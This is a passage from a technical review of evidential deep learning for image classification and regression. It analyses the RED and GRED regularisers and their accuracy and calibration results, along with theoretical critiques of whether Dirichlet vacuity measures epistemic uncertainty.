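$$L_{\mathrm{cor}} = \begin{cases} -u\,o_y & o_y < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This version bypasses the activation, which matters most for ReLU. At zero evidence, RED's formula would require the logarithm of zero, while the new formula still has a derivative of −1. It would also help a ReLU network when a wrong class has evidence and the labelled logit is negative, because the evidential loss cannot raise the labelled logit in that case. The change matters less for SoftPlus, since the derivative of RED's formula is already close to $-u$ when the logit is very negative. However, the tables of accuracy, few-shot and face-restoration results include regularised versions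 of every activation except ReLU, which fails most often without regularisation.

With the exponential activation, the switch turns the term off once evidence for the labelled class reaches one unit. Well-classified examples then get their gradient from the loss alone, as they would without RED.

The switch also stops evidence from growing indefinitely when labels carry no information. Suppose a group of similar images has random labels, with all classes equally likely, and the network gives every class the same evidence. The marginal likelihood loss is then the same at any level of evidence. Without a penalty, RED's term keeps raising every logit, and vacuity drifts towards zero. Low vacuity would be defensible after thousands of such images, which would show that the labels really are random, but the term has the same effect with only a handful. Under GRED, evidence stops rising at one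 unit per class, which leaves vacuity at 0.5.

The regulariser may switch off too early when there are many classes. With a hundred classes, one unit of evidence gives the label a probability of only 0.02. At that point, the marginal likelihood loss has a derivative of about −0.5 for the labelled logit, so it can continue the learning. Squared error has a derivative of about −0.02, so an example could stay near one unit of evidence for a long time. The main GRED results use the marginal likelihood loss and do not test this.

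Pandey and colleagues also propose a new activation:

$$e_k = \begin{cases} o_k + 1 & o_k > 0 \\ \exp(o_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shifted exponential linear unit (SELU) shares its abbreviation with an older, different function. It has the exponential's slope below zero and grows linearly above zero, which avoids enormous evidence values. But because its slope never exceeds 1, a model using it corrects large amounts of wrong evidence as slowly as one using SoftPlus.

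The function equals ELU plus 1. Li and colleagues chose ELU, so their concentration parameter is this same function if the usual 1 is added. GRED instead uses the function for the evidence and adds another 1, so the gradient of the loss still fades near zero evidence and the regulariser is still necessary.

The table gives test accuracy without and with the regulariser, as percentages averaged over three runs.

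| Dataset | SoftPlus | SELU | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.20 → 98.61 | 98.08 → 98.68 | 98.83 → 98.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.15 → 95.28 | 95.21 → 95.32 | 95.24 → 95.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.61 → 76.09 | 75.50 → 75.86 | 75.76 → 76.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 90.25 → 90.63 | 90.15 → 90.58 | 90.01 → 90.63 |

Every figure rises, but only by 0.1 to 0.6 points. On the two CIFAR sets, most of the gains are about as large as the variation between runs. The new activation is not the most accurate on any of the four datasets.

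### What the regulariser recovers

The gains are much larger when the misleading-evidence penalty is strong. The next table gives RED's accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the 2023 experiments. The numbers in parentheses are the changes from the same exponential network without the regulariser.

| Penalty weight $\lambda_1$ | Marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.26 (+0.01) | 76.19 (+0.28) | 75.55 (−0.15) |
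| 0.001 | 76.43 (+0.31) | 76.35 (+0.12) | 75.73 (+32.78) |
| 0.01 | 76.14 (+0.12) | 76.13 (+0.18) | 75.35 (+74.35) |
| 0.1 | 74.62 (+1.90) | 74.69 (+0.67) | 74.00 (+73.00) |
| 1 | 68.62 (+66.03) | 69.40 (+32.04) | 66.61 (+65.61) |
| 2 | 62.33 (+61.36) | 63.93 (+50.99) | 63.01 (+62.01) |

In Pandey and Yu's main comparison, which uses $\lambda_1 = 0.001$, the regulariser raises accuracy from 76.12% to 76.43% with the marginal likelihood loss and from 42.95% to 75.73% with squared error. The second gain almost exactly offsets the drop caused by the penalty, since the squared-error network reached 75.70% with neither the penalty nor the regulariser.

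The regulariser is mainly useful for limiting the accuracy lost to the penalty. Without a penalty, it has almost no effect on CIFAR-100, where an exponential network already matches softmax, and it slightly lowers accuracy in some other tests. In a five-class test with one labelled photograph per class, the regulariser lowered accuracy from 57.11% to 56.27% without the penalty, but raised it from 27.43% to 54.68% at $\lambda_1 = 1$.

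The protection is incomplete, since RED still loses 12 to 14 points as $\lambda_1$ rises from 0 to 2. Other choices can also protect a network. At $\lambda_1 = 1$ with the expected cross-entropy, SoftPlus without any regulariser reached 73.10%, compared with RED's 69.40%.

With RED, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 90% to 92% under all three losses at a penalty weight of 10. At a weight of 50, it fell to between 27% and 65% and varied widely across the squared-error runs.

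Pandey and Yu also repeated their count of low-evidence training images, using CIFAR-100, the marginal likelihood loss and $\lambda_1 = 1$:

| Average evidence per class | Exponential | RED |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | 48,318 | 30 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,563 | 16,292 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 68 | 8,832 |
| More than 1 | 51 | 24,846 |

Only 30 of the 50,000 images remain near zero evidence. But about a third still average at most 0.1 units of evidence per class, so their vacuity is at least 0.91.

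The count would fall in this way even if the network had learned nothing. If a network cannot distinguish the hundred classes and gives each the same evidence, the gradients of the marginal likelihood loss cancel across all the images. That leaves the regulariser, which pushes evidence up, and the penalty, which pushes it down. With the exponential activation and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the two balance at about 0.13 units of evidence per class. Every image would then be above the 0.01 threshold, while accuracy stayed at 1%.

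The rise in accuracy from 2.59% to 68.62% is therefore stronger evidence than the count. The balance point may explain this rise. At 0.13 units of evidence per class, the gradient of the loss for the labelled logit is about 12% of the softmax gradient, which may be enough for the network to start learning useful features. As those features separate the classes, the loss can raise evidence for each input's correct class.

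RED also comes close to the experiment suggested earlier for testing whether lost gradients cause the collapse, because it adds only a gradient that is largest at low evidence. Accuracy recovers, which supports this explanation for the exponential activation. But RED also strengthens the gradient at higher evidence, so the result would be more convincing if the papers reported whether the newly learned images were the ones that had previously lost their evidence. GRED's switch removes most of the added gradient at higher evidence, and accuracy still recovers.

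### Better accuracy, worse calibration

On CIFAR-100 at $\lambda_1 = 1$, the unregularised model had 34.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 1.6%. Pandey and colleagues report about 70% accuracy for GRED, but a calibration error of 26.4%. Judged by calibration alone, the unregularised model looks far better, even though it had partly collapsed.

GRED's error comes from underconfidence. If its accuracy exceeds its confidence throughout the range, its average confidence must be about 44%. With 100 classes, one class needs about 77 units of evidence to reach a probability of 44% when the others have none. The penalty makes larger amounts hard to learn, because a feature that supports the right class in one image often supports a wrong class in another.

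Both models became more underconfident as the penalty grew, and their calibration was similar at most settings. So the regulariser restores accuracy but does not correct the underconfidence. GRED is still more useful at $\lambda_1 = 1$, because a user could rescale its probabilities after training, but rescaling would not recover the accuracy the other model lost.

The regulariser barely changes how well confidence ranks the predictions. With the exponential activation, it raised accuracy from 99.20% to 99.40% among the 20% of test images with the most confident predictions, and lowered it from 96.54% to 96.40% among the most confident half. Because of that drop, the paper's statement that GRED matches or beats the best baseline at every cut-off is not quite right, but both differences are too small to matter.

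### Harder training conditions

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data. Pandey and colleagues generated these images with the fast gradient sign method at a strength of 0.05 and trained exponential networks on CIFAR-100 with $\lambda_1$ at 0.1 and 1. The networks learned to classify attacked test images reasonably well with the regulariser but did badly without it. The paper reports these results only as curves.

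For the few-shot test, the researchers adapted a large pretrained image transformer to all CIFAR-100 classes, using one or five labelled images per class. At $\lambda_1 = 1$, the regulariser raised the exponential network's accuracy from 37.5% to 46.5% with one image per class, and from 49.1% to 77.0% with five. Networks using SoftPlus or the new activation improved by similar amounts. These gains are the largest in the 2025 tables, which would make sense if a network trained on few examples has little chance to learn useful features before the penalty reaches full strength.

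The last application was CodeFormer, a model that restores damaged photographs of faces. It divides the image into 256 positions and, for each one, chooses an entry from a codebook of 1,024 learned image components. Choosing an entry is a classification problem, so the researchers replaced the softmax with an evidential output. They measured the quality of the restored faces by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better:

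| Version | Without regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeFormer, softmax | 21.90 | – |
| Evidential, ReLU | 6.62 | – |
| Evidential, SoftPlus | 21.17 | 21.81 |
| Evidential, SELU | 21.31 | 21.84 |
| Evidential, exponential | 21.46 | 21.79 |

The regulariser recovered most of the quality lost in the change to an evidential output, but no version in the table beat the original softmax model without a further change. The exponential version beat it, with a score of 22.33, when it replaced the single entry with an average wherever vacuity was high. The average covered the ten entries with the most belief, weighted by that belief. Averaging tends to reduce squared error whenever a model is unsure, and the table has no result for the softmax model with the same averaging, so the comparison doesn't show that the improvement requires an evidential output.

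The face experiments also show a reason to use the penalty. Without it, the evidential model had a vacuity below 0.01 for every codebook choice, including the wrong ones. With $\lambda_1 = 0.01$, vacuity spread over a wider range, and choices with lower vacuity were more often correct.

### Evidence on unfamiliar inputs

A term that raises evidence during training could also raise it on inputs that should have none. Pandey and Yu checked this with networks trained on CIFAR-100, using SVHN as the unfamiliar images:

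| Model | Mean vacuity, CIFAR-100 | Mean vacuity, SVHN | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.323 | 0.768 | 0.880 |
| RED | 0.273 | 0.755 | 0.883 |

Vacuity fell by 0.050 on familiar images and by 0.013 on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them widened slightly. The regulariser did no visible harm on this test, but the rise in AUROC does not show an improvement, because the test used only one collection of unfamiliar images and the paper does not report variation between runs for these figures.

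The gradients suggest that harm is more likely when training images have high vacuity. Each image raises the bias of its labelled class in proportion to its vacuity, and an input that activates no features gets its evidence from the biases alone. In the hundred-class network that had learned nothing, the balance of 0.13 units of evidence per class corresponds to a vacuity of 0.88, so the network could not give any input a vacuity near 1.

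As a network learns its training images, their vacuity falls and the upward pressure on the biases weakens, which may be why the SVHN figure moved so little. With a strong penalty, many training images keep a high vacuity and the pressure continues. A useful test would measure vacuity on several unfamiliar collections at $\lambda_1 = 1$, where the regulariser has the most effect.

In the few-shot experiments, Pandey and colleagues found a much larger improvement in detection. With five images per class and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from SVHN rose from 0.633 to 0.882. They scored each image by one minus its highest class probability, so this result does not show how well vacuity would separate the two datasets. The unregularised network had also learned little about the familiar classes, which would weaken any detector based on its predictions.

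### Mislabelled and ambiguous examples

Some training examples, such as mislabelled ones, may be better left at zero evidence. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the label "cat". A network that has learned from other dogs gives the photograph evidence for "dog", and the loss and penalty then push this evidence down. If the evidence for "cat" is also low, the photograph ends near zero evidence, where its gradient is so small that the wrong label has almost no further influence on the weights.

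The correct-evidence regulariser removes that filter. While the photograph has 40 units of evidence for "dog" in a ten-class network, the term's derivative with respect to the "cat" logit is only −0.2, so it raises that logit weakly. As the evidence for "dog" disappears, the derivative approaches −1, and the term pushes the network at full strength towards the wrong label. An ordinary softmax network faces similar pressure, so RED is not unusually vulnerable, but it loses a protection that the unregularised evidential network may have had.

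The regulariser can also misrepresent uncertainty about ambiguous images. If half the images of a certain handwritten shape are labelled 4 and half are labelled 9, the regulariser raises evidence for both digits, so vacuity falls and dissonance rises. This is the right description when the training set contains many such images, but it is misleading when there are only two or three, because they give little basis for judging how the labels divide.

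These effects follow from the gradients, but neither paper measures them. Pandey and Yu leave noisy and incomplete data to future work. One could test how much the filter matters by flipping a known share of the training labels and comparing accuracy and vacuity with and without the regulariser.

### Comparisons by other researchers

All the results above come from the group that designed the regulariser. Liu and colleagues discuss RED in their 2026 paper on generalised evidential deep learning (GEDL), but they leave it out of their experiments because they found no trained models or matching results on uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs.

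Liu and colleagues object that weighting the term by vacuity is a heuristic without a unified Bayesian justification. The objection is fair because Pandey and Yu chose the weight to produce a gradient of −1 at zero evidence and did not derive it from a probability model. The term raises evidence for the labelled class whether or not the network classifies the example correctly, although Liu and colleagues describe RED as encouraging evidence for correctly classified samples. It was meant to help misclassified examples with no evidence.

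The most important missing comparison is with removing the penalty. In Re-EDL, Chen and colleagues removed it and detected unfamiliar images better, without any correct-evidence term. RED and GRED help most at penalty weights that lower accuracy, which a user would choose only if the penalty improved vacuity enough to justify the loss. Hayta and colleagues found such an improvement for ranking mistakes on familiar words. A fair test would train networks with neither term, with each term alone and with both, then compare their accuracy, their ranking of mistakes and their detection of several kinds of unfamiliar input.

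### Counterparts in regression

Evidential regression has to restore its gradients under different constraints. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, in *Deep Evidential Regression*, place a second-order distribution over the unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian. The network outputs four numbers that define this normal-inverse-gamma distribution:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\gamma, \frac{\sigma^2}{v}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad v > 0,\; \alpha > 1,\; \beta > 0$$

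The prediction is $\gamma$. The aleatoric uncertainty is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, and dividing it by $v$ gives the epistemic uncertainty. For the parameter $\alpha$, whose raw output $o_\alpha$ loses its gradient as $\alpha$ approaches 1, Ye and colleagues add the term

$$L_{U} = -|y-\gamma|\,\log\!\big(e^{\alpha-1}-1\big) = -|y-\gamma|\,o_\alpha$$

The logarithm undoes the SoftPlus activation, as it undoes the exponential in RED, so the new term's derivative with respect to $o_\alpha$ is $-|y-\gamma|$. This derivative depends on the size of the prediction error rather than the uncertainty, so it does not shrink as $\alpha$ grows. The new term also opposes an existing penalty, $|y-\gamma|(2v+\alpha)$, which lowers evidence when the error is large. If the new term has the larger coefficient, the two together raise $\alpha$ most where the prediction is worst, which lowers the reported uncertainty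 there.

To test the term, Ye and colleagues started networks in the problem area by giving them a large negative bias. In estimating depth from indoor photographs, the calibration error was 0.226 for the standard method and 0.024 with the new term. With an ordinary start, the errors were 0.137 and 0.029. On nine small standard datasets, the prediction errors were close to those of a network trained on the likelihood alone. The forced start shows that the term can free a stuck network, but it doesn't measure how often networks get stuck in ordinary training.

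Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*, concentrate on $v$, which acts as the number of virtual observations behind the predicted mean. They argue that a network facing difficult examples may lower $v$, attributing its errors to uncertainty instead of correcting them. Differentiating the likelihood loss for the prediction gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = -\frac{(2\alpha+1)\,v\,(y-\gamma)}{v(y-\gamma)^2 + 2\beta(1+v)}$$

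which tends to zero with $v$, so the prediction itself stops improving. Their remedy adds the prediction error, weighted by the inverse of the total uncertainty, $v(\alpha-1)/\big(\beta(1+v)\big)$. Training holds this weight constant. The paper prints the term with a squared error, but the gradient it derives is that of an absolute error.

The weight in this term contains $v$ as a factor, so the added gradient vanishes at the same rate as the one it is meant to replace, although Wu and colleagues state that the term guarantees a gradient for the prediction everywhere. The term does not raise $v$ either, because the weight is held constant during differentiation. Wu and colleagues report lower prediction errors on real-world datasets, with little loss in the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The lower errors more likely arise because the term gives prediction errors more weight while $v$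 is still well above zero. RED's term, by contrast, is strongest at zero evidence.

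## Does the evidence measure what the model does not know?

A regulariser can restore learning from a training example, but it does not determine what the resulting amount of evidence means. In the urn example, evidence was the number of balls drawn. If a network's evidence worked this way, it would grow with the number of training examples that resemble the input, and vacuity would measure epistemic uncertainty. Several theoretical papers argue that training with the usual losses cannot make a network's evidence behave this way.

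### Two requirements and a missing signal

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) summarises two requirements proposed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022). The first is that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. The second is that the second-order distribution should shrink to a single point with unlimited data.

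Bengs and colleagues examined the expected cross-entropy with a reward for keeping the Dirichlet spread out. Without the reward, the best fit is a single point even for a small dataset, which leaves no uncertainty for more data to reduce. With a large reward, the distribution never shrinks to a point. They also claimed that a reward that is too small violates the first requirement.

Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of the last two results. The proofs assign a differential entropy of zero to a distribution concentrated at a single point, but the correct value is minus infinity, because the log density grows without limit as a distribution narrows. With the correct value, the claim about small rewards fails, and the claim about large ones becomes stronger because the distribution never shrinks to a point when the weight is positive.

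A second paper by the same three researchers, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), asks whether a better loss could exist. A loss is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster minimises its expected value by reporting their true belief. Cross-entropy is proper for ordinary probabilities, but the paper argues that virtually no loss is proper for second-order distributions.

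A two-class example shows the difficulty. Suppose the correct second-order distribution is a Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1). Drawing a probability vector from it and then a label from that vector gives each class half the time. A Dirichlet with parameters (10, 10) gives labels in exactly the same proportions. For a loss $\ell(\hat q, y)$ that compares a reported distribution $\hat q$ with one label, the expected value is

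$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k\,\ell(\hat q, k)$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of the correct distribution. The loss depends on that distribution only through its mean, so no such loss can reward (1, 1) in one case and (10, 10) in the other.

Shen and colleagues point out that this result covers only losses of this form. If researchers can construct a suitable target distribution by some other means, they can train a network to match it directly.

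### A reference distribution

Jürgens and colleagues propose such a target. It is the distribution of predictions at a fixed input that would result from collecting many new training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary classifier on each. They call this the reference distribution. It is wide where the prediction depends heavily on which examples were in the sample. They do not present it as the one true measure of ignorance, since it also depends on the network and the training method.

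They tested evidential training against this reference in a simulation with two classes and a single input $x$. The probability of the first class was

$$\theta(x) = 0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$$

and the training inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, which left the range from 0.5 to 1 without data. For the reference, the researchers trained a small network on each of 100 fresh samples. They then trained an evidential version with the same hidden layers, which output the two parameters of a Beta distribution. They did this for 100, 500 and 1,000 training points.

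The results depended on where the average is taken in the loss. The expected cross-entropy, which averages the loss over the distribution of $\theta(x)$, gave an extremely narrow distribution without regularisation, indicating almost no uncertainty about $\theta(x)$. An entropy reward with a weight of 0.01 widened the distribution, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data.

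The marginal likelihood loss averages the probabilities first and so depends only on the mean. Many Beta distributions then fit equally well, and separate training runs on the same 1,000 points gave very different parameters. (The 1 that standard evidential classifiers add narrows the choice without removing it. With two classes, evidence of 8 and 0 gives a probability of 0.9, and so does evidence of 17 and 1.)

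Training for longer did not help. With the unregularised expected cross-entropy, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. The researchers also tried entropy weights from 0 to 0.5 and measured the distance to the reference at 100 inputs, but no weight made that distance small.

Their general theorem is weaker than this experiment may suggest. It states that for any source of data, the learned distribution differs from the reference for some weight and some input, so a well-chosen weight could still work. Their proof gives a reason to doubt this, because it shows that the weight fixes a total amount of epistemic uncertainty for the training points.

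### The fixed target

Shen and colleagues derive exactly what the best-fitting network outputs when a penalty of weight $\lambda$ applies to the whole Dirichlet, including the evidence for the labelled class. Let $\eta_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ at an input, and let $q$ be the Dirichlet density that the network outputs there. Averaged over the labels, the expected cross-entropy with the penalty is

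$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}\Big[-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log p_k\Big] + \lambda\,D\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf 1)\big)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. The flat Dirichlet has the same density everywhere, so the penalty equals $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log q(p)]$ plus a constant. Collecting the terms gives

$$L(q) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}\Big[\log q(p) - \log\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k^{\eta_k/\lambda}\Big] + \text{constant}$$

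The product is, up to a constant factor, the density of a Dirichlet with parameters $1+\eta_k/\lambda$. The loss is therefore $\lambda$ times the divergence from that Dirichlet, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two match:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}, \qquad S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda K}{1+\lambda K}$$

The number of training examples does not appear in these formulas. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best-fitting network gives every familiar input 10 units of evidence, so $S = 20$ and the vacuity is 0.5. The labels determine how the 10 units divide among the classes, but not the total.

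More data do not add evidence because each example adds its own penalty, and the total penalty grows as fast as the information from the labels. Suppose the same input occurs $n$ times, with $n_k$ labels for class $k$. If the loss counted the penalty only once, with a weight of 1, the optimum would be a Dirichlet with parameters $1+n_k$, which is the exact Bayesian answer. Averaging that loss over the $n$ examples gives the penalty a weight of $\lambda = 1/n$. A fixed weight of 0.1 is therefore right for an input that occurs ten times. It gives ten times too much evidence for an input that occurs once, and only a hundredth of the correct evidence for one that occurs a thousand times.

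The formula also explains the simulation by Jürgens and colleagues. With two classes and a weight of 0.01, the target strength is 102 at every training input. Where $\theta(x) = 0.7$, the target standard deviation is about 0.045, roughly the sampling error of a proportion estimated from 100 observations. This standard deviation is the same whether the training set has 100 points or 1,000.

The derivation assumes that the network can fit each input freely and that training finds the optimum. To test whether its result holds for real networks, Shen and colleagues trained several Dirichlet models on increasing amounts of data. They included prior networks, belief matching and the two kinds of posterior network, but not the 2018 method. On held-out inputs, accuracy rose with more data, but average mutual information stayed almost constant. They found the same pattern on images and on points from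 three two-dimensional clusters.

The constant is very small at the default weight of 0.0001. For a clearly labelled image with ten classes, the target mutual information is about 0.0004, compared with 0.37 when there is no evidence. It therefore matters little in practice that the mutual information stays above zero even with unlimited data. It is more worrying that the target is just as low for a network trained on only a few examples.

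The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the weight $\lambda$. An image whose label is never in doubt should have an aleatoric uncertainty of zero. With ten classes, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, the expected entropy at the target is 0.009 when $\lambda = 0.0001$ but 1.49 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Shen and colleagues confirmed experimentally that the estimate changes with $\lambda$.

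### What changes under the 2018 penalty

The penalty in the original method does not apply to the labelled class's evidence, so the formula for the fixed target does not hold. Shen and colleagues note that squared error has no such simple formula even with the full penalty. Numerical methods can still find the optimum in small cases.

The table gives the best-fitting vacuity for an input with two classes, assuming the network can choose its evidence freely. The 2018 objective is squared error, including the variance term, with a penalty weight of $\lambda_1 = 1$. The last two columns show what exact counting would give.

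| Share of labels in the first class | Full penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2018 objective, $\lambda_1 = 1$ | Counting, 10 labels | Counting, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 0.17 | approaches 0 | 0.17 | 0.002 |

Under the 2018 objective, no finite amount of evidence is optimal for a consistently labelled input, so the amount the network gives depends on when training stops and on the other examples used to train the same weights.

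When labels conflict, each label adds a penalty on evidence for the other class. If the labels are evenly split, the optimal evidence is only 0.12 units per class, even if the network has seen a million such inputs. The optimal vacuity therefore depends on how much the labels disagree, which is aleatoric uncertainty. This fits the original method's aim of reducing evidence for examples that the network cannot classify correctly, but it conflicts with interpreting vacuity as a lack of data.

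So the central criticism also applies to the 2018 method, although the fixed target does not. In both cases, the optimum depends on the label proportions and the penalty weight, not on the number of examples.

Under the full penalty, the target for every input like the training data is $1/\lambda$ units of evidence, which is never zero. But the gradient still vanishes at zero evidence, so a familiar example can get stuck there because optimisation fails to reach the target. The work on zero-evidence regions addresses this failure, whereas the theoretical critique is about the target itself. A regulariser such as RED can help training reach the target, but it does not make evidence a count.

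A strong full penalty can make this failure hard to recognise. With a hundred classes and $\lambda = 1$, the target is one unit of evidence in total, or 0.01 per class, which gives a vacuity of 0.99. That is exactly the threshold Pandey and Yu used to count low-evidence images, so a perfectly trained network would have every image at the threshold. Pandey and Yu trained their own networks with the penalty that spares the labelled class. Under that penalty, consistently labelled images should have plenty of evidence, so their counts do indicate a problem.

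### Vacuity as distributional uncertainty

Liu and colleagues accept that vacuity does not vanish with more data. Like Malinin and Gales, they separate distributional uncertainty, which is about the class probabilities for an input, from epistemic uncertainty, by which they mean only uncertainty about the network's weights. Because an evidential network has only one set of weights, they conclude that vacuity measures distributional rather than epistemic uncertainty.

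They support this reading with a generalised form of Bayes' rule, in which a temperature $\tau$ controls how much each observation counts:

$$q_\tau(p \mid y) \propto p_y^{\tau}\,\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha_0) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0 + \tau y)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ contains the prior parameters and $y$ is the label vector. With $\tau = 1$ this is the usual update for one observation. Minimising the divergence from the tempered distribution gives the expected cross-entropy with a full penalty of weight $1/\tau$, so a weight of 0.0001 is equivalent to counting each label as 10,000 observations. The derivation gives the loss a Bayesian form, but it does not justify counting one label 10,000 times.

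Their method, GEDL, restores the full penalty and changes two settings that earlier methods had fixed by hand. The prior weight depends on the total evidence $E$:

$$W = \frac{K + C_w K E}{1 + K E}$$

The prior weight starts at $K$ and moves towards a constant $C_w$ as evidence grows. With ten classes and $C_w = 2$, one unit of evidence reduces it from 10 to 2.7. A Bayesian prior is normally set before seeing the data, but this one depends on the network's output for each input. GEDL also sets $\tau$ to a constant divided by a running sum of Dirichlet strengths. The sum only grows, so $\tau$ falls during training, and the target evidence depends on how long training lasts. Liu and colleagues interpret this as controlling the effective sample size, but $\tau$ does not count the examples near an input.

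To test their interpretation, they compared vacuity with mutual information and with the total variance of the class probabilities. All three changed together as the Dirichlet strength changed, but this is weak support because all three are computed from the same Dirichlet parameters. In a more informative test on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the three measures rose with the corruption, while the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble did not follow the same pattern. This suggests that vacuity measures something other than uncertainty about the model's weights.

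On CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, GEDL's vacuity had an AUPR of 92.6, compared with 85.0 for R-EDL, but its standard deviation between runs was 6.0. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, GEDL scored 85.4 and R-EDL scored 87.7. The Bayesian derivation therefore does not consistently improve detection.

The new interpretation answers part of the critique. If vacuity measures whether an input belongs to the familiar distribution, a constant low value on familiar inputs is acceptable, however many there are. But vacuity should then also be high on unfamiliar inputs, and nothing in the loss requires that.

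### When a ranking is enough

Many uses of uncertainty only require ranking inputs from least to most certain. For example, a hospital might send the least certain tenth of its scans to a specialist. This works even with a fixed target, as long as the network gives doubtful scans less evidence than clear ones. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential networks detect unfamiliar inputs well even though their uncertainty has no quantitative meaning.

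The scale of the evidence matters when a system combines different sources. Suppose two networks learn from the same data, one with a full penalty of 0.01 and the other with 0.001. At their optima, the first gives 100 units of evidence to each familiar input and the second gives 1,000. A system that adds their evidence would give the second network ten times the influence, even though it learned from the same data.

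The quality of the ranking has to be tested empirically. *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026), an introduction to *probly* from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), explains that only second-order representations can express what a model does not know. A Dirichlet output is one, but the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues shows that having a second-order representation does not guarantee useful uncertainty estimates.

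One study compared more than 20 methods on ImageNet. For selective prediction, it withheld the most uncertain predictions, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged that accuracy over every possible withholding rate. For detection of unfamiliar images, it used one group that resembles ImageNet classes ("near") and another that differs more ("far").

| Method | Selective prediction | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
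|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Standard evidential | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

The standard evidential network did worse than an ordinary network on all three measures. The selective prediction score also depends on accuracy, so ranking may not fully explain that gap, but AUROC measures only ranking. ImageNet is an especially hard test for this method because, with a thousand classes, the standard prior weight requires 8,990 units of evidence to reach a probability of 0.9. The evidential network trailed by less on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 0.861 on near images and 0.890 on far ones, compared with 0.872 and 0.912 for the ordinary network.

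These results differ from those in earlier papers, such as the comparison by Shen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where evidential networks detected unfamiliar images well. The two studies used different networks, training settings and unfamiliar images, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together, they show that the method does not reliably detect unfamiliar images.

Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects the examples for people to label next. Epistemic uncertainty should help identify the examples from which the model would learn most. The scores below are percentage accuracies averaged over all rounds.

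| Method | Handwritten-letter measurements | Synthetic table | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random choice | 93.4 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
| Standard evidential | 17.7 | 60.6 | 62.2 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 96.0 | 78.3 | 84.3 |

Poor choices of examples alone are unlikely to explain the evidential network's 17.7% average. Every model started with 1,000 random letters, and the ordinary network's average over eleven measurements implies that it reached at least 27% with those alone. The evidential network averaged less than that even with thousands of extra labels. It probably failed to learn the 26 classes properly, so this result is weak evidence about whether choosing examples by vacuity yields useful ones.

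The results for the other methods also give reason to doubt active learning as a test of epistemic uncertainty. On both tables, choosing examples to label by their total uncertainty usually worked better than choosing them by their epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty helps because it is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful.

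### Adding uncertainty about the model

Shen and colleagues trace the fixed target to the use of a single set of weights. Their remedy begins with 100 ordinary classifiers, each trained on a different random 80% of the training data. For each training input $x_i$, these give 100 probability vectors $p^{(j)}(x_i)$. A single Dirichlet network then learns to give those vectors a high density, by minimising

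$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\log \mathrm{Dir}\big(p^{(j)}(x_i)\mid\alpha(x_i)\big)$$

This process is called distillation. The Dirichlet's target can now depend on the amount of data, because classifiers trained on more data should agree more closely. In the growing-data experiment, the distilled network's mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike that of the other models. A prediction still needs only one forward pass, but training needs 100 extra networks.

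The subsets share many examples, which probably makes the disagreement between the networks too small. For a simple average, the variance between random 80% subsets is only a quarter of the variance between fresh samples of full size. If classifiers behaved the same way, the distilled network would report about four times as much evidence as the reference distribution justifies. The networks' different random starting points may offset some of this excess.

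On CIFAR-10, the distilled network's AUROC averaged 94.9 across four kinds of unfamiliar image, with mutual information as the score. This was only slightly better than belief matching, the best single-network method, which averaged 94.3. The standard evidential network averaged 92.9. The advantage of distillation was larger on CIFAR-100, where a network distilled from 100 classifiers that differed only in their random starting points averaged 75.7, compared with 70.6 for belief matching and 66.9 for the standard method. But distilling the variation caused by dropout in one network gave only 58.8, which is worse than the standard method, so the benefit of distillation depends on the source of the variation.

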